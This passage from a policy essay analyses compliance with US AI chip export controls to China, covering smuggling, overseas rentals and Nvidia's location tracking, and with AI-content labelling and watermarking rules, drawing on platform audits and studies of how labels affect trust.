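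### Renting chips abroad

These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, which the controls generally allowed before November 2026. Renting may have mattered more than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it came from domestic chips and remote access to foreign data centres.

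Renting was avoidance rather than evasion, but the boundary between them was unclear. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reports that some Chinese companies may then have bought advanced chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, BIS (2026) stated in guidance that such purchases had needed a licence all along, under an older rule that was still in force. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's statements about past rentals "contestable", and such legal disagreements make breaches difficult to count.

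Early signs suggest that data centres will comply with the new limit. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that Malaysia planned to warn data centres about companies on American blacklists. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, though prices can fall for many reasons. The deadline for existing customers has not arrived, but these operators seem to be preparing to obey a foreign government, probably because they depend on it for chips, so whether they consider the rule legitimate may hardly matter.

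### What the controls achieved

Chinese laboratories expect the new rule to slow them down. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, would need a year or more to release one if it lost all access to overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

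The sources were anonymous, and chips were only part of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) harder, which had already delayed Z.AI. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two pressures together. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model that it says matches models three to four times its size. A shortage of chips can push developers to use them more efficiently.

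The controls can still delay Chinese laboratories even if smugglers supplied a third of the computing power inside China, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies. Chinese buyers paid more for smuggled chips, could not order them openly in large quantities, and had few good substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. ChinaTalk puts China's total at about 14% of the world's supply. That share would probably have been larger without the controls, though how much larger is unknown.

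### How much does distrust explain?

Profit explains much of the smuggling. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $10 million batch can bring in an extra $5 million to $10 million before costs. If the authorities catch one smuggler in four, the fine would have to exceed $20 million at the lower markup, or $40 million at the higher one, to make the trade unprofitable on average. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent.

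The timing of the smuggling also supports this account. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States restricted exports of the H20. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall when the restriction was lifted. Traders' trust in the American government is unlikely to have fallen sharply in April and recovered in July, so it probably doesn't explain the change in demand.

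Weak enforcement made the profits easy to keep. BIS stopped shipments to the company at the centre of the Supermicro case long before prosecutors announced charges. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so traders there face no penalty. In the deterrence account, smuggling depends on both the price gap, which is the reward, and enforcement, which determines the expected penalty. To measure their effects separately, researchers would need one to change while the other stayed the same. If Malaysia hired more customs inspectors while chip prices in China held steady, a fall in smuggling would show the effect of enforcement, provided the trade had not moved to another port.

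A third account is that people in China feel no duty to obey because they believe the rule serves American interests rather than safety. The rule gives them grounds to think so. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a "larger geopolitical effort", and BIS presents the November rule as protecting national security and American technology. Coverage depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters, so a careful Chinese laboratory faces the same limit as a reckless one. Supporters can reasonably reply that keeping powerful AI from a rival's armed forces is itself a safety measure, but that gives a Chinese company little reason to feel bound by the rule.

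A lack of felt duty to obey the controls explains little of the known smuggling. The accused include employees of an American company, who had no obvious national grievance. A limit that bound American and Chinese laboratories equally would better test whether the current rule's one-sidedness causes smuggling. If smuggling continued at the same rate while the price gap and enforcement stayed the same, one-sidedness would not have been the cause.

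Distrust may explain more about governments. China could ban the resale of smuggled chips but has not. It might decline to help enforce any foreign rule that reduced its computing power, whatever it thought of Washington's motives. But if it believed the controls protected everyone, it would at least have a reason to help.

### Chips that report their location

If customs officers cannot find smuggled chips, the chips could transmit their location. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the Chip Security Act required tracking when lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and it left room for later measures such as a "kill switch", which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

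China treated the same idea as a threat. After the United States allowed H20 sales again that summer, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in, PC Gamer reported. The agency also demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor, but China later restricted H20 imports. Chinese officials may have feared a backdoor or wanted buyers to choose Chinese chips. Either way, American lawmakers had made the suspicion more believable by publicly proposing to track chips.

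Nvidia rejected both the accusation and the idea. It argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that hackers would eventually exploit any built-in control, and pointed to serious flaws researchers had found in the 1990s Clipper chip. It accepted monitoring software that users knew about and agreed to. Nvidia's security argument is much stronger against kill switches than against location reports, because an attacker who controlled a kill switch could shut down hospital scanners, while one who intercepted a location report would learn where some chips were.

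Nvidia has since moved closer to tracking its chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help prevent smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). In 2025 the company had defended "optional software features, controlled by the user". These customers will still know that the software is there, but they can no longer refuse it if they want Nvidia's chips. Faisal reports that the software can track chips for American government audits. The requirement is unlikely to reassure the officials who asked whether the H20 had a backdoor, although it does not show that the chip ever had one.

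The industry may also have overstated its public doubts about tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, later recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

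Fleet Intelligence works out a chip's location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If a chip answers a message within two thousandths of a second, it cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

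NVIDIA's location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It can distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one in China, but not from one just across the border in Malaysia. This imprecision is partly an advantage for checking an export rule, because the method can show which country a chip is in without identifying the building.

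### Agreements between states that distrust each other

An agreement to limit computing power would need the same kind of checks, because each government would expect the other to cheat and could not safely comply without verifying what the other was doing. But every useful check reveals something to a rival, and a distrustful government will suspect that the rival wants to learn more than it admits.

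The talks of autumn 2026 avoided this problem by promising little. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats were already pressing President Trump over his dealings with President Xi when the two met in September. The United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After a second meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Nobody could prove that either side had broken a spoken promise, so it needs no inspectors. The incident channel seems more useful, since each side can test it before relying on it.

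The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to far more intrusive inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. Each let the other inspect its bases at short notice, and for 13 years each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. They could do this without first trusting each other because both governments wanted the missiles gone, both accepted the same intrusion, and each could check the other's compliance. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

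Chip tracking lacks that reciprocity. An American company collects the data, the American government may audit it, and Chinese inspectors see nothing in return. China would have more reason to accept a system that covered both countries' chips, that engineers from both could examine, and that reported only which country a chip was in. The system would also need to exclude any shut-off function, because a rival could use one as a weapon to disable a country's data centres.

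Even a fair system would be harder to run than the missile treaty. Missiles are large and have few uses, while a chip fits in a suitcase and can be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films. Inspectors who knew where a chip was would still have to examine software that companies and armies keep secret to find out what it was being used for.

Surprise inspections would help but are more intrusive. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the American bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which might give a data centre time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors give short notice for that reason. A government that asks for surprise inspections abroad should expect to receive them at home, and American AI companies might resist them as firmly as Chinese ones.

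### If controls reached ordinary owners

The current controls hardly affect home users. The RTX 4090, one of the most powerful gaming cards of 2022, scores about 5,300 on the measure in the November rule, so someone would need more than 2,000 of them to reach the limit.

Foster plans to go further with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would check the licence before the chip could connect. The bill seems aimed at powerful data-centre chips, but home computers tend to catch up with older data-centre hardware. If the threshold stayed fixed while gaming cards improved, the rule could eventually cover millions of people without a new vote in Congress.

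Such a rule would also bring back the off switch that Nvidia opposes. If a chip cannot connect without a valid licence, anyone who can cancel the licence can in effect switch the chip off. Gamers might then fear what a later government would do with that power, as many rifle owners did.

The record of smuggling would then be a poor guide to behaviour, because ordinary owners would not profit from breaking the rule. Their compliance would depend more on whether they thought the rule reasonable, how much trouble it caused and what other owners did. If the check ran automatically, most people would probably leave it alone, just as most employees pay the tax that their employer withholds. But a few skilled programmers could publish a way around the check, and the authorities would be unlikely to punish everyone who used it. Legislators could avoid much of this conflict by raising the threshold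 as home computers improve.

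## Compliance records of labels and provenance marks on AI content

Chip controls and licences bind a limited number of companies, but labels on AI-made pictures also depend on the public. The company that runs the image generator has to mark the picture, the platform that hosts it has to keep the mark and show it, and readers have to notice the label and believe it. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that companies often failed to add or show the mark, so many readers saw no label, whether or not they would have believed one.

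### How marks work and how they get lost

C2PA is a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An AI service that follows it attaches a record of the tool used to the picture it generates. The record can also include the author and later edits. The service signs the record by using a secret key to calculate a code from the record and the picture together. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record.

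The signature exposes tampering, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that a screenshot creates a new file without the record. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, add that platforms often strip file data automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The privacy concern is reasonable, because an ordinary photograph's file may include the location where it was taken.

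A watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator can add one by changing pixels very slightly or by hiding a pattern in the random noise from which it builds the picture. A screenshot copies the watermark too, so the watermark tends to last longer than a signed record. But detecting it requires the right software, which the developer may keep private.

Developers can mark AI text through the model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would fall in the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model picks favoured words 65% of the time, the count is about 130, which chance would almost never produce. If someone then rewrites half the text, the count drops to about 115. Human writing reaches that level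 about one time in 50, so a detector that flagged text at 115 would falsely accuse many writers.

In the last step, the platform checks the file for marks it recognises and adds a visible label such as "AI-generated" to the post. This fails when the generator and the platform use different signals. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Meta AI writes its notice into a standard field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not checking. A platform can also put the label where few people look. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that 40% of AI labels on Instagram appeared only in the post's description.

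### Legal duties

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Generators | Hidden mark | Hidden mark and visible label | Hidden mark, optional visible label, free detection tool |
| Platforms | Encouraged to label deepfakes | Must check files and add labels | Must show provenance data from 2027 |
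| Ordinary users | Exempt when acting privately | Must declare AI content | No general duty |

The EU's rule is Article 50 of its AI Act, which carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also requires professional users to disclose deepfakes, which are AI content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. *Watermarking* (2026) explains that a July amendment gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add hidden marks. All audits so far predate that deadline, so they cannot show how well companies obey the full rule.

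Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations have signed the code and points out that Article 50 doesn't require independent testing of the marks companies put on AI content. A company could therefore practise a form of creative compliance by adding a mark that only its own software can find and that disappears after light editing, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had broken the rule.

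China's rule is more explicit about uncertainty. A platform that finds a hidden mark must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it has only the user's declaration, it must say that the content may be AI-generated, and if it has only detected traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. An AI provider may omit the visible label at a user's request, but the user must then take responsibility for labelling and the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

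California's law started on the same day as the EU's, as the research centre CREATe notes, and covers generators with more than a million monthly users. In an early check in August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for the free detection tools the law requires and found that seven providers did not seem to have one. Only one of the tools it did find recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

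### How many generators mark their output

Before Article 50 applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators and found a hidden mark in the output of 19 (38%). Eight out of ten companies that had built their own models added one. Most of the others were apps and websites running someone else's model, and their images often lacked a watermark even when the model's developer offered one.

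Visible labels were rarer. Nine of the 50 generators added one, but five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or buying a subscription. That left four (8%) with a label that users couldn't simply switch off. An app that charges for removing the label has a financial reason to make it annoying rather than lasting.

Large developers now mark most of their output. In September 2026 the second team led by Rijsbosch made 17 pictures and videos with ten widely used tools and found hidden marks in 15 of them. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that major developers also began to watermark text when Article 50 took effect. These findings are weak evidence about obscure apps, where someone who wanted an unmarked picture would probably go.

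### What platforms keep and show

Researchers test a platform by uploading AI content they made and checking whether a label appears. Indicator published 516 such posts on five platforms in 2025, and only 169 (33%) got a correct label. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, and Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test that September.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
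|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| All uploads | Not given | 61% |

The two tests used different files, so the table may exaggerate the improvement. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to its own pictures, although it helps run the group behind the standard. The September test had only 8 to 17 files per platform. In that test, all four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube missed OpenAI's files, even though these carried several kinds of mark.

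A label added on one platform may be lost when the picture is moved to another. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, the platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect had survived. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its label to the downloaded file. In an earlier test by The Washington Post, whose report is copied in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept a video's signed record.

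Researchers' uploads are also easier to label than real posts, because nobody has tried to remove the marks. The September study therefore examined 500 public posts by hand. Among posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which (33%) had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes too. The median deepfake in the wider sample had 160,000 views.

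### The penalty for honesty

People who use AI may have good reason not to disclose it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants judged people and firms that did or did not admit to using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

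Disclosing AI use still reduced trust when people explained that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. It also reduced trust when disclosure was compulsory, according to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments. Even under a labelling law, then, people who honestly label their work may lose some of their audience's trust.

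A later study by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. People who learned of AI use saw the work as less normal, the worker as less committed and the result as less authentic, and these judgements lowered their trust. Schilke and Reimann call this a loss of legitimacy. Legitimacy here means that the way of working seems proper, not that a government has the right to require labels. They warn that disclosure can penalise those who comply even when their work is just as good.

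Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it, and the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that the threat of exposure could make people comply if detection were strict. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 30% by being exposed. Hiding the AI use is then better for the designer's reputation unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. A colleague in the same office might face a risk that high, but an anonymous account posting fake flood pictures does not.

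Users who don't disclose AI content run little risk of being penalized by platforms. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only a few platforms do more than add the missing label themselves. In the inequality used earlier, c ≤ pF + L + k·s, the loss of trust raises the cost c of complying, while the expected penalty pF is close to zero, so even someone with a strong sense of duty might leave the label off.

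Some experiments found a smaller penalty or none. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), news readers lost trust when the disclosure was detailed but not when it was a single line, though the single line did lead more readers to check the sources. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. If that result holds more widely, the penalty could shrink as AI use becomes normal. It may also be smaller for a joke picture than for a designer's paid work, since people don't expect a joke to take much effort.

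### What readers do with a label

A label could be useless if people distrust whoever applies it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussion groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Half worried that whoever ran the labelling system would abuse that power, and one participant doubted that a platform would "do the right thing". Many also said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes.

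The same researchers then ran an experiment with 1,354 people and got different results. Participants judged 24 social media posts, each pairing a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

Labels helped slightly with the fakes they were meant to catch, raising the rate at which participants rejected false claims with AI images from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also made people doubt true claims that had AI images, and made them more likely to believe false claims that had real photographs. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a weak sign that it was true.

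Participants kept relying on the labels even when a third of the labels were wrong, though they may not have noticed the errors. Still, as with vaccine mandates, what people said they would do was a poor guide to what they did. The discussion groups had suggested that people would trust labels too little, but participants in the experiment trusted them too much.

Partial compliance is risky because labelling some posts can make unlabelled ones more credible. Suppose platforms label a third of deepfakes, each label lowers belief in the post by 3 percentage points, and each missing label raises belief by 1.5 points. Across 99 deepfakes, the 33 labels remove 99 points of belief and the 66 missing labels add 99, so there is no net change. These effect sizes are invented, but *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes research on fact-checking warnings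 which found that posts without a warning gain credibility, even after researchers explain that not every post has been checked. That research also found that a warning works better when people trust its source, which is the best support in this section for the worry that labels from distrusted sources will be less effective.

People who believe a label saying that AI wrote a message may still find the message about as persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. On average, the argument raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI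 label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

Distrust of the label cannot explain this null result, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. They apparently judged the argument on its merits. The messages were factual and dealt with policies few people had firm views on, so a label might matter more on an emotional or deceptive message. In a British experiment with a representative sample, a label made an article seem less accurate but had little other effect (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025).

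A label's content may matter more than its source. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which a notice that AI had made a post reduced belief in misleading posts but barely changed whether people meant to engage with them. Labels warning that a post might mislead did more to discourage sharing. But these warnings require someone to judge the claim, whereas a platform can add an "AI-generated" label by reading a file. Distrust of the platform would probably matter much more for the warnings.

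### Distrust, cost or technical loss

Suppose generators mark 80% of AI pictures, platforms keep and show half of those marks, and half of the readers who see a label believe it. Readers would then correctly identify 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of AI pictures from their labels. That share would rise to only 25% if generators marked every picture, but to 40% if either platforms kept and showed every mark or readers believed every label they saw.

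The experiments suggest that more than half of readers believe labels. If 95% believe a label, as in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, and platforms label 33% of deepfakes on sensitive subjects, readers correctly understand about 31% of them. Persuading the remaining 5% of readers would add less than two percentage points. Readers may trust a researcher's label more than a platform's, and some never notice the label, but most of the loss clearly comes from deepfakes that platforms don't label.

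Companies can fix many of the faults that look technical, such as stripping files and missing some signals, when they want to. Every platform in the September test recognised Gemini's marks, and TikTok showed that a platform can attach its label to a download. Brendan Quinn, who heads IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Cost and commercial interest explain that lack of will better than distrust does. Labelling brings in no revenue and may make posts less popular, and until recently platforms faced no penalty for failing to do it.

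The speed of improvement also counts against distrust as the main cause. Instagram went from labelling 14% of test uploads to 82% in six months. The tests differed, but the choice of files alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, and public trust in platforms or governments is very unlikely to have improved as much. On YouTube, the share of labelled posts rose sharply among videos from the third quarter of 2026, soon after the company introduced a new detection system. Legal deadlines were also approaching, and the deterrence account would predict better compliance as they drew near.

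Distrust could affect compliance most among the people who post. Creators added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, so many users do disclose. But among the 43 deepfakes on sensitive subjects, Rijsbosch and colleagues found only one caption that mentioned AI. Some of those who didn't disclose may have feared losing their audience's trust and others probably wanted to deceive, but the posts alone are not enough to tell which. A more trusted government would not help with the first motive, because it comes from the audience's distrust of people who use AI.

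Automatic labels would help with users who stay silent about AI use out of embarrassment, because silence would no longer protect them from the penalty. The labels would do little about people who intend to deceive, who can strip the marks or run an open-weight generator that never adds any.
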